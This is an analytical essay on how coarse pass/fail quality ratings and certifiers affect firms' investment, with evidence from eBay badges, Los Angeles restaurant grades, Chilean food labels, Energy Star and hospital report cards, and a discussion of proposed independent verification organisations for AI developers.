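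Camboni and Carnehl's best robust test, the "step test", combines a quality requirement with an effort requirement. In the last row of the table, any passing product has a quality of at least 2.3, so a pass is always worth at least 2.3. Productive developers can reach a quality of 3 at a cost of about 2.296, so they will do it however pessimistic buyers are. Buyers who understand this will pay at least 2.65 for a pass, which just covers the other developers' cost of 2.645. The higher quality requirement stops productive developers from settling for 2.3, and the effort requirement lets the others pass with lower quality.

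In this model, developers can hide evidence of their inputs but cannot fabricate it, and each unit of effort improves the product. Safety procedures may violate both assumptions. A developer can write a manual that nobody follows, or hire safety staff and ignore their advice. The step test limits the damage by requiring a minimum result from every developer, but a regulator would have to check that the effort the test counts is real.

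Letting people see a developer's effort can also reduce it. Boleslavsky and Kim give an example in which the developer's reward rises quickly at first as people become more confident in the outcome, and then levels off. If effort e costs 0.4e² and the rating rule is the best one for the developer, the developer chooses an effort of about 0.83 when nobody can see it and only 0.71 when everyone can. When people can see effort, a moderate amount earns most of the credit. This drop doesn't happen if the reward rises in proportion to people's confidence.

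### eBay's 2016 redesign

eBay has tried both approaches with its Top Rated Seller badge, which it introduced in 2009. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2025) studies a redesign that replaced most consumer reports in the criteria with eBay's own records of what sellers did. The working paper (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) gives the details. eBay announced the change in September 2015, and it took effect in February 2016.

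| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Neutral or negative feedback, low ratings for item description or shipping time, buyer claims, seller cancellations | Unresolved claims where eBay found the seller at fault, seller cancellations |
| Highest defect rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Late deliveries | Part of the defect rate, through buyers' ratings | At most 5%, mainly from tracking data |

eBay lowered the defect limit because it had narrowed the definition of a defect, and chose 0.5% to keep the number of badged sellers about the same.

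The old criteria were noisy, especially for small sellers. A seller needed at least 100 transactions and $1,000 in sales over a year. Suppose each order has a 2.5% chance of a defect, above the 2% limit. A seller with 100 orders would still meet the limit 54% of the time by luck, and one with 1,000 orders 18% of the time. Cutting the chance of a defect to 1.5% would raise these figures to 81% and 92%, so the same improvement adds 27 percentage points to the small seller's chance of a badge and 74 to the large seller's.

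Hui and colleagues studied a change in eBay's criteria for seller badges, using data from October 2014 to August 2016. They compared product categories by how critical buyers were, measured by how often they complained about transactions that the new criteria would count as good. Badges immediately became more evenly distributed across categories, because sellers no longer lost them for having critical customers. Within six months, sellers had improved on the measures in the new criteria, especially in categories with less critical buyers. Sellers in the more critical categories had just become more likely to qualify, so they had less reason to change.

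Sellers also aimed for the threshold, as the theory of pass marks predicts. After eBay announced the new limits, sellers who had been just below the standard improved much more than those just above it. Hui and colleagues conclude that removing noise encourages effort by giving sellers more control over the result, but also lets them work out exactly how little effort is enough.

The published study also found that in categories where eBay's records agreed more closely with consumer reports, buyers valued the new badge more and were more likely to buy on eBay again. An input measure is therefore less useful to buyers the less it reflects their own experience, even if sellers respond to it. Sales also seem to have shifted towards large sellers.

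eBay's badge redesign is only partial evidence about ratings that work without payments, because badged sellers got a 10% discount on eBay's commission for listings that showed the badge. Buyers could also still see the consumer feedback that eBay had dropped from the badge criteria, although about 99% of it was positive. If a safety regulator stopped publishing incidents and rated only procedures, buyers would have less information than eBay's buyers had.

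## Who issues the rating, and what if developers pay for it?

eBay, which awards the Top Rated Seller badge, also earns a commission on what the badged sellers sell. Many certifiers likewise get their income from the firms they rate, so they differ from the regulator in the basic model, which wants safer products and nothing else.

### Keeping to the announced rule

A regulator that cares only about average quality has little reason to break the rating rule it announced. Developers have already invested by the time it issues ratings, so the ratings can't make those products safer, and the regulator gains nothing by passing a bad product or failing a good one. It also loses nothing by doing so, which means its honesty depends on something outside the model, such as needing people to believe its ratings of next year's products.

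A regulator that also wants buyers to be well informed has a reason to publish exact results instead of only pass or fail. Suppose the pass mark is 2, and a developer of ability 1 builds to a safety level of 1 and fails. Publishing the exact result would give buyers useful information and earn the developer 1. But if developers expect the regulator to do this, they will ignore the pass mark.

A rater is more tempted to turn a fail into a pass if it benefits from what the market pays, like a school that wants its graduates hired or a certifier that takes a share of its clients' sales. With a mark of 2, turning a fail into a pass raises the developer's reward from 0 to 2. Developers who expect the rater to do this spend nothing on safety, and buyers who expect it pay nothing for a pass.

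Buyers can limit the problem by counting passes. If they know that about two thirds of developers should pass, they can spot a rater that dishonestly passes everyone. A rater could still fail one developer to pass another, but this doesn't change the total the market pays, so a rater that cares about the total has no reason to do it, though one with a favoured client does. Counting also works poorly in an industry with few developers, because buyers cannot tell an unusual year from a dishonest rater.

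### What a profit-seeking certifier sells

According to DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, the main result of Lizzeri's 1999 paper is that a monopolist charges for a test that gives the market no information. For example, if quality is already fixed and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a certifier that publishes exact scores does best with a fee of 0.25. Half the firms pay it, so the certifier earns 0.125 per firm in the market. If it instead certifies anyone who pays, and buyers assume that an uncertified product has quality 0, a certificate is worth 0.5 to every firm. The certifier can then charge all of them almost 0.5, and buyers learn nothing about quality.

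This strategy fails when developers choose their quality. A certificate that anyone can buy gives developers no reason to invest, so buyers would pay nothing for it and the certifier would earn nothing. Albano and Lizzeri find that a monopoly certifier instead provides noisy information. Developers then produce the same quality as they would for a single powerful buyer that set its own purchasing terms.

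The table compares such a certifier's choices with a regulator's in the market with ability density 2θ. The certifier charges a flat fee before the test, and the last column gives its income per developer in the market.

| Rule | Fee | Developers rated | Average quality | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, pass mark 1.155 | 0 | 67% | 0.770 | 0 |
| Regulator, full disclosure | 0 | 100% | 0.667 | 0 |
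| Certifier, full disclosure | 0.289 | 67% | 0.538 | 0.192 |
| Certifier, pass mark 0.577 | 0.289 | 67% | 0.385 | 0.192 |
| Certifier, best random rating | 0.237 | 100% | 0.475 | 0.237 |

The certifier's best pass mark excludes the same third of developers as the regulator's but requires exactly half as much of the others. Developers who spend more to reach a higher mark have less left to pay in fees. The certifier earns the same from full disclosure as from this pass mark, so it has no reason to prefer the rule that gives buyers safer products.

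The certifier earns more with the random rating. Xiao describes Albano and Lizzeri's version, in which the certifier publishes a product's quality with some probability and otherwise gives every tested product the same result. Weaker developers then receive part of the reward for stronger developers' quality, which lets them afford the fee.

A regulator that funds itself through a flat fee faces a milder form of the same trade-off. A developer of ability 1 will accept a mark of up to 2 when testing is free, but only up to 1.8 when it has to pay 0.18 to be tested.

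### Fees that depend on the result

A developer cares about its market reward minus any fee. If two schemes leave it with the same amount at every level of quality, it makes the same choice under both. A regulator that can vary its fee with quality could therefore reproduce the effect of the 1.155 pass mark while publishing everything. It would charge the developer of a product of quality q a fee of q if q fell below 1.155, and q − 1.155 otherwise. The developer would keep nothing below the mark and 1.155 at or above it, just as under a pass/fail rating.

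The design of the rating therefore matters only when such fees are unavailable. Xiao notes that Albano and Lizzeri reached the same conclusion.

Fees can also raise quality more than any rating can. Suppose the regulator can pay some developers as long as it collects enough from others to break even. In the same market, Xiao's formula then gives an average quality of 0.950, compared with 0.770 under the best pass mark. The fee rises with quality to a peak of about 0.22, for a developer of ability 0.577, and then falls. Roughly a third of developers, the most able ones, receive money. The developer of ability 1 builds to a quality of 2, spends everything that buyers pay it, and gets 0.575 from the regulator.

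A regulator with its own money could set a higher pass mark. For the two developers with abilities 0.6 and 1, the best single mark was 1.2. If the regulator added 1.33 to the reward for every pass, both would accept a mark of 2.

A flat fee due in advance cannot reproduce these incentives, and the design of the rating matters again. Such a fee also removes the gain from tampering with results, which could save the regulator 0.575 on the best product alone in the break-even scheme. But a certifier may still want the same client to come back next year.

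### When developers choose whether and how to be rated

Being rated often costs money, and many schemes are voluntary. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example with fixed quality and a certificate that costs 0.4, a pass mark left buyers better informed than exact scores because more firms applied. An "honours" scheme does better still. The certifier gives a plain pass to products between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes the exact quality of anything better. Buyers value a product with a pass at 0.6 and one without a certificate at 0.2, so the difference just covers the cost. Buyers' average squared error falls to about 0.011, from 0.021 under the best pass/fail rule.

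Harbaugh and Rasmusen also checked whether voluntary labels are coarser than mandatory ones in practice. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five of the mandatory labels they found gave fine or exact grades. This fits their prediction, but five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may have other reasons to prefer detail.

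Their argument mostly fails when developers choose their quality. A coarse grade attracts middling firms because buyers pay them for the average quality of a group that includes better firms. Under a pass/fail rating in the investment model, every developer that passes chooses exactly the quality required, so no better firms raise the average. A developer of ability θ can keep at most θ/2, which it earns by choosing quality θ. If a rating costs 0.2, developers with ability below 0.4 will stay unrated under any rule without randomness.

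Developers may also choose the test itself. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller that doesn't know the quality of its product and picks a test in private. Some tests return no usable result, so a seller with a bad result can hide it and claim to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if it discloses the result. If it discloses nothing, they allow for the possibility that it is hiding a bad result, and this sets the price of the product.

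If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fifth of tests return no result, sellers settle on a pass mark of about 0.31, which is also the price of an undisclosed product. A higher mark would not last, because some failing products would be worth more than that price, and the seller could gain by secretly switching to an easier test. A regulator that wanted prices to track quality as closely as possible would set the mark at about 0.57.

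The tests also tend to be simple. The price of an undisclosed product depends only on the results that sellers hide, so dividing the passes into finer grades does not change that price. If a pass/fail test is cheaper or more reliable, sellers will use it. But DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers who already know something good about their product choose harder tests to set themselves apart, and that a monopoly certifier sets a higher passing mark than sellers would.

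In the investment model, letting developers choose their certifier weakens the incentive to invest, even when every certifier is honest and buyers know every standard. Adding an easier certifier has the same effect as adding a silver award below gold, because a developer of ability 1 that would have met a mark of 2 will go to a certifier with a mark of 1. If certifiers compete by offering whatever mark suits each developer, all developers build to the quality they would have chosen under full disclosure, so the rating still informs buyers but no longer produces extra investment.

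### Independent verification organisations for AI

Several American proposals would give private certifiers a role in AI safety. In the leading version, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it, the state chooses the safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers against them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such an organisation. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed. In September, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

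Connecticut has gone furthest towards trying the idea out. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with metrics and targets. The department then agrees minimum verification and auditing standards with each one. A verifier must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data. (UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists a second act, Public Act 26-100, that also provides for a verification pilot.)

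If each of the five verifiers sets its own standard, developers can pick whichever standard they prefer, and the theory of certifiers predicts that they will pick an undemanding one. The department can prevent this by setting the same demanding minimum for all five, so that verifiers compete only on cost and competence. The act allows such a minimum but does not set its level.

The main benefit to a verified developer is that it can present its verification as evidence if someone sues it over personal injury or property damage, provided the harm falls within what the verifier checked. It cannot do so against the state, or if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

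*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stronger benefit. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their systems. Certification would cover the whole firm, because developers update individual models almost weekly.

Liability protection for developers that pass is a form of payment, because it saves them money. Suppose it is worth 0.5 to a developer of ability 1. The highest mark that the developer will accept then rises from 2 to about 2.41. If buyers paid nothing for safety, the developer would still accept a mark of 1, whereas a rating alone would achieve nothing. Liability protection therefore has a considerable advantage where the people at risk are not the customers.

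People harmed by misuse pay for the liability protection, because they lose a claim against the developer. The protection is also poorly targeted, because it is worth as much as the damages a developer would otherwise pay for a certified product. A developer whose product still does a lot of harm after certification therefore gains more than one whose product does hardly any. The protection also removes some of the reason developers have to improve beyond the certification standard. Ball limits this loss by covering only misuse by customers.

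### Who chooses and pays the verifier

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could take a package to a more compliant competitor if an agency's staff doubted that it deserved the top rating. Evaluators of AI systems already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

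Money can also influence a verifier that isn't paid for a particular result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may own shares in AI companies where they used to work, or may hope for a job at a company they assess. A flat fee is enough to keep a rater honest in Xiao's model, but it would not remove either of these conflicts of interest.

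Defenders of the idea reply that the government would not do better. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules go out of date quickly. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and would lose their licence if they failed to deliver the outcomes the government set. Connecticut's act lets the state revoke a licence for such failures, including when a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Ball also proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and argues that the government should authorise several private bodies so that their approaches can be compared.

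Whether the threat of losing its licence is enough to stop a verifier from granting undeserved passes depends on how many clients it has. Suppose a verifier has five equally large clients, and one will leave unless it gets a pass it doesn't deserve. Refusing would cost the verifier a fifth of its income, while granting the pass would cost it all of its income if the state found out and revoked its licence. A verifier that cares only about income will therefore refuse only if the chance of revocation is above 20%. With a hundred equally large clients, a chance above 1% would be enough. Few companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so their verifiers would be closer to the first case. Scholl argues that the penalties for the rating agencies, which also had government approval, came about a decade late and never threatened their survival.

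One remedy is for companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests. The AI company Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if developers still chose their evaluators and the pool paid for each assessment, a strict evaluator would still lose income, so someone other than the developer would also have to assign the evaluators.

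Compulsory verification stops developers from staying out, so coarse grades are no longer needed to attract them. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only to satisfy a legal requirement tend to do the minimum. The theory predicts that developers will do the same under any pass/fail rating. Lower censorship would fix this if buyers paid attention to the detailed results.

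AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that those who assess the risk lose their own money if they underestimate it. Safety inspection has grown out of insurance before. Fire underwriters set up the testing bureau that became UL, and Koivula and Tlaie trace TÜV, the German safety inspection organizations, to an association that over 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

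Insurance gives this incentive only for harm that the developer is legally liable for, and only up to the amount that the insurer can pay. Certificates that reduce the developer's liability therefore weaken the incentive, because they protect the insurer from claims too. Insurance also brings back payments that depend on quality. If an insurer cut a developer's premium by 0.5 for each extra unit of quality, a developer of ability 1 whose results were fully public would build to a quality of 1.5 instead of 1, without any pass mark.

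## Have coarse ratings raised quality in other industries?

Governments and online platforms have rated restaurants, cereals, refrigerators, hospitals and sellers, some of them for decades. The theory predicts that when a rating has a pass mark, firms that can afford to reach it improve until they do, many stop exactly there, and firms with high costs give up. The records from these ratings provide a test of that prediction.

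Suppose a city starts grading its restaurants, and afterwards the grades improve and fewer people fall ill. Restaurants may have invested in becoming cleaner. Customers may have moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones, and this sorting prevents illness without making any kitchen cleaner. Grades may also have risen through gaming, where inspectors mark more generously or restaurants fix only what inspectors look at, and the food is no safer. The theory of pass marks concerns investment, so evidence that customers respond to a rating matters mainly because it shows that firms would be rewarded for investing.

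### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, but restaurants had not displayed the scores. Under the rule, each restaurant got a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card with their exact score. This is almost the reverse of lower censorship, because the county published exact results for the worst restaurants and gave all the best ones the same grade.

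Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and used tax records to measure their revenue. Inspections came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score did. Once restaurants had to display the card, revenue rose 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant had sales of about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in nearly $15,000 more from diners.

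Some cities in Los Angeles County were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display the card. In those cities, restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A, although in theory buyers will pay nothing for the quality of a firm that declines to show a rating. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners had heard the cards were compulsory and assumed that a restaurant without one had not been inspected yet. A firm that hides its rating therefore loses its reward only if buyers know it has one.

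Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but part of the rise came from changes in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory display of the cards. This estimate is less reliable than the one for revenue because every restaurant inspected after January 1998 received a card, so it comes mainly from comparing scores before and after that date.

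### The dispute over food poisoning

Scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13% in Los Angeles County in 1998, while they rose by 3% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards had reduced these admissions by about 20%, and that customers switching restaurants could not explain the whole reduction.

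Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the debates it identified. The paper reproduced the original estimate and then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California in the early and middle 1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. The outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles introduced its cards. Neighboring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, yet its salmonella cases followed much the same course.

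| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. It showed admissions falling by roughly a quarter, the same as for Los Angeles in their data. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and allowed food-related and other digestive illnesses to follow separate trends, the effect of the cards disappeared.

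In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They accept that the fall is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have influenced restaurants in nearby counties too. The egg outbreak is a simpler explanation, because the rule's influence on nearby counties would have to be about as large as its effect in Los Angeles, and it could not account for the decline in cases before 1998.

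The cards may still have improved health. Ho and colleagues, who took up the question because they were planning a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and the surrounding county, found that food-related admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% reduction would be hard to detect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The best remaining sign that restaurants invested is a 19% fall in violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation or walls in bad repair. Jin and Leslie argue that an inspector cannot easily overlook these, because the next inspector would see that they had been there for some time.

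### Inspectors who round up

Before Los Angeles introduced the grade cards, restaurants' hygiene scores were smoothly distributed. Afterwards, there was a tall spike at exactly 90 and a smaller one at 80. The theory predicts a spike at a pass mark, but Jin and Leslie thought it much more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation or two to help restaurants that had just missed an A.

*Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) used about 140,000 restaurant inspections from 2014 to 2016 to test whether inspectors are more lenient when a restaurant's grade is at stake. Most violations carry a fixed deduction, but for eleven of them the inspector takes off either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. A restaurant that has already lost 8 points and has one such violation ends up with either 90 and an A or 88 and a B. A cleaner restaurant that has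 lost only 4 points gets an A either way. Its violation should, if anything, be milder, so it should get the smaller deduction more often. Instead, Makofske found that restaurants whose grade was at stake were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction.

Makofske gives several reasons to doubt that the restaurants produced this pattern themselves by doing just enough for an A. The pattern holds for all eleven violations, including improper hand washing, which takes almost no effort to correct while an inspector is watching. Two thirds of the restaurants that got an A in this way did so only once in the two years, although a restaurant aiming for the threshold should have been able to hit it repeatedly. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have altered the grade in as many as 4.2% of all inspections, and in more than a quarter of those where the choice of deduction decided the grade.

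In 2017 the county responded by taking off 3 further points when a restaurant had more than one 4-point violation. This gave inspectors a new reason to record a violation as minor, since a second serious one could now lower a restaurant's grade. Makofske (2025), *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule put a grade at stake. The inspectors who did this most seem to have been stricter in general, so removing them might make inspections worse.

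The problem also occurs outside Los Angeles. Ho, in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how they graded restaurants, including grade inflation in San Diego. A spike at the pass mark is therefore weak evidence of investment when the person awarding the score has some discretion. The evidence is better where firms print their own measurements on the package or test their products in a laboratory.

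### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required a warning label on the front of packaged food that exceeds a limit for sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. This is a pass/fail rating that marks only the failures. In the first stage, the limits were 350 kilocalories and 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams of food. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, compared the contents of breakfast cereals before and after the rule took effect.

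| | Calories | Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Products above the limit in 2016 | 55 | 27 |
| Of these, below the limit by 2018 | 13 | 9 |
| Of these, just below it | 8 | 6 |
| Average per 100 g, before | 383.6 kcal | 21.5 g |
| Average per 100 g, after | 372.8 kcal | 19.1 g |

This is investment in the theory's sense, because the cereals themselves changed. The comparison covers only two dates, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but a general shift towards healthier food would not have left so many products just under the limit. Reformulation seems to have been worthwhile for a minority of products, since three quarters of the cereals that started above the calorie limit did not get below it.

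The reward came mainly from shoppers. Using sales records from Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, Barahona and colleagues found that sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones in the same stores. People had often misjudged which cereals were high in calories, as a survey in Argentina showed. Sales of cereals they had wrongly thought low in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down through the end of the data, while sales of those already known to be high in calories recovered within six months. A warning therefore reduces a firm's sales much more if buyers didn't expect it. The same law also gave firms a reason to avoid the label by banning labelled products from schools and banning advertising them to children under 14.

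Barahona and colleagues estimated a model of the cereal market to separate sorting from investment. If firms had changed neither recipes nor prices, the labels would have cut sugar intake from cereal by 6.8% and made consumers better off by 1.1% of their cereal spending. When firms could respond, the gain to consumers was 70% larger. By this estimate, roughly two fifths of the benefit came from firms' responses and the rest from shoppers switching products.

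The best limit also depended on whether the regulator was rating a fixed quality or encouraging firms to invest in improving it. The limit that gives shoppers the most information separates the healthier existing cereals from the less healthy ones. A regulator that expects firms to reformulate should choose a stricter limit, which in the model reduces sugar intake by a further 38% and raises consumers' gains by 20%.

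Shoppers interviewed in Chile did not realise that firms might be aiming just below the limits. This conflicts with the theory, which assumes that buyers expect a passing product to only just meet the pass mark. Buyers who don't realise this will overestimate the quality of unlabelled products. Avoiding the label is then worth more to firms, which strengthens their incentive to reformulate, but shoppers pay for healthier food than they get.

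*Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of the Chilean law, estimates that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%, through reformulation and healthier choices combined. Bunching varied greatly between types of food, consistent with differences in reformulation costs, as the theory would predict.

### Energy Star refrigerators

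American law limits how much electricity a refrigerator of a given size and design may use. To carry the Energy Star label, a model had to use at least 10% less than that limit until 2004, 15% less until April 2008 and 20% less after that. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) recorded the efficiency of the full-size models manufacturers offered over this period.

Most of the models just meet either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement, and few go further. Each time the government announced a stricter Energy Star requirement, a year in advance, manufacturers introduced models that met it within the year and dropped the old ones once it took effect. The cluster at the Energy Star requirement would not have moved each time if it had only reflected what was cheap to build or what customers liked. This is the clearest case of firms investing just enough to meet a threshold.

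Houde measured the reward using a change in the requirement in April 2008. At one large retailer, 1,193 models lost their label overnight, although the refrigerators themselves had not changed. The manufacturers' recommended prices for these models then fell by 2% to 6% relative to other models, and the prices customers paid fell by 1% to 3%. Some of these estimates become too small to distinguish from zero when Houde leaves out models that never had the label. Other comparisons also put the label's effect on price between 1% and 6%.

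Each manufacturer tended to sell both models at the legal limit and models that earned the label, so the models at the limit were not simply the work of high-cost firms that gave up on the label. Houde argues that manufacturers offer an efficient model to customers who value the label and a basic one to everyone else. The gap in the middle therefore looks like the one the theory predicts, but it arises for a different reason.

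Houde raises the possibility that manufacturers also held back, because showing how efficient a refrigerator can be might lead the government to set a stricter requirement next time. The basic model leaves out this motive because it does not include future changes to the requirement.

### Hospitals that choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Unlike the ratings above, these report cards gave detailed figures. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but providers also began to avoid the sickest patients. Overall, spending rose and health worsened, especially for people who were already very ill.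 Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

The reward was a better reputation with patients and referring doctors, and a hospital could earn it without any surgeon operating more safely. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. Its expected death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate drops to 2.9%. Perfect risk adjustment would remove this advantage, but doctors can see warning signs that the official records miss.

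This failure happened because hospitals could choose which cases went into the measure. Coarseness did not cause it, and a pass mark would not have prevented it, because a hospital just short of a pass would have had an even stronger reason to turn away its next difficult case. A manufacturer whose product goes through a fixed test has less control over what is measured.

### What happens to firms below the mark

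No study described here directly measures exclusion, which would require showing that firms that could not afford the mark invested less than they would have under exact disclosure. In most of these industries, another rule limits how far weak firms' quality can fall. Los Angeles closes a restaurant that scores below 60 twice in a row, and refrigerators must meet a legal minimum for efficiency.

One study suggests that firms try harder after just missing a mark. *Disclosure Policies in Inspection Programs* compares restaurants with identical past scores, some of which a rule had downgraded to a lower letter. The downgraded restaurants got 17% to 27% fewer demerits afterwards. Because the past scores were the same, this is good evidence that the grade itself motivates restaurants. But these restaurants were probably close enough to the better grade to win it back, and the theory predicts that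 firms give up when they are further below the mark.

eBay offers a different view of the bottom of a market. In 2009 it replaced its old badge for good sellers with a stricter one, and fewer sellers qualified. Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, compared product categories where the change removed many badges with those where it removed few. More new sellers entered the categories that lost the most badges, and the newcomers included more very good and more very bad sellers. The stricter badge was worth more to the best sellers. It also made the sellers without one look better as a group, because they now included some who would have qualified before. Xiao's model rules out this benefit to weak firms. The change at eBay is mostly evidence about who enters a market, and says less about whether existing sellers improved. (eBay's 2016 change of criteria gives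 better evidence of that.)

### Coarse ratings against exact ones

The theory's central claim is that a coarse rating can produce more investment than publishing exact scores. Testing it would require two similar groups of firms, one with published exact scores and the other with only a published pass or fail, and a measure of quality that neither firms nor inspectors could manipulate. None of the studies above has this design. Most compare a coarse rating with what came before it, usually an exact figure that few people looked at.

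Chilean cereals list their sugar and calories on the back of the box, as they did before the coarse label, and refrigerators must carry exact EnergyGuide figures whether or not they qualify for Energy Star. Buyers in these two markets could therefore still see moderate quality, which a pass mark hides in the theory, and the coarse label seems to have worked because people noticed it. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) finds that Energy Star may help some refrigerator buyers pay attention to energy use, but may lead others to ignore the more accurate figures. A large share of buyers ignore both labels, and some who rely on Energy Star pay much more for it than they can expect to save on electricity.

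Lower censorship relies on exact results above the mark to keep the best firms improving. The exact energy use of every refrigerator was public, but few models went beyond the requirement. Houde argues that when enough buyers rely on the simple label, manufacturers stop offering highly efficient models. If the same is true elsewhere, publishing exact scores alongside a pass mark will achieve less than the theory suggests unless the scores are as easy to use as the mark.

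Two changes on the review site Yelp allow a closer comparison of coarse ratings with exact scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp began to show hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low scorers relative to the others. Yelp then added a warning to the pages of the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received the warning were also less likely to earn another. The warning used the same low-score threshold as before, so people could already have worked out most of this information. Louisville restaurants had displayed grade cards since 1996, and when their exact scores appeared on Yelp in 2013, independent restaurants became significantly cleaner, according to another study that Makofske cites. Greater visibility would explain why both adding a coarse warning to exact scores and adding exact scores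 to a coarse grade had an effect.

Los Angeles is the only case here where the regulator kept useful detail out of customers' sight, by posting a letter in the window instead of the score. Makofske argues this was a mistake. If exact scores were posted, a restaurant at 90 would have a reason to reach 95, and an inspector would have little reason to turn an 89 into a 90. But the county has never displayed exact scores for its better restaurants, so this is also an untested prediction.

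The most direct comparison is a simulation of Medicare Advantage, the programme through which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover to older Americans. The government combines many measures to rate plans from one to five stars in half-star steps. It also pays more to plans with at least four stars, so insurers invest partly to earn those payments and only partly to attract buyers. Vatter (2025), in *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, estimated how buyers choose plans and how insurers decide on quality, then simulated other scoring rules. A well-designed score did better than giving buyers full information, because insurers with market power would otherwise provide too little quality. A pass/fail certificate achieved almost all of the gain, and more than half of the gain came from better plans rather than better-informed choices.

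These results support the theory's central claim, though they depend on the estimated model correctly predicting how insurers would behave under rules they have never faced. The two models also differ in why quality is too low. Vatter's insurers provide too little because competition is weak, whereas in Xiao's model the regulator wants more quality than buyers will pay for.

That leaves bunching as the best-supported prediction. It appears in Chile and among refrigerators, where firms themselves moved to the mark, and in Los Angeles, where inspectors probably produced much of it. There is also good evidence that firms will invest to reach a mark when customers reward them for it, even if the reward is only a few per cent of the price. The advice about where to set the mark, with pass/fail ratings for industries where able firms are common and exact publication for those where they are rare,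 is almost untested. Testing it would require estimates of firms' costs in many industries that use different kinds of rating. Chile's food categories would be a good place to start because they share one set of limits but have very different costs of reformulation.

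## Would ratings of AI developers work this way?

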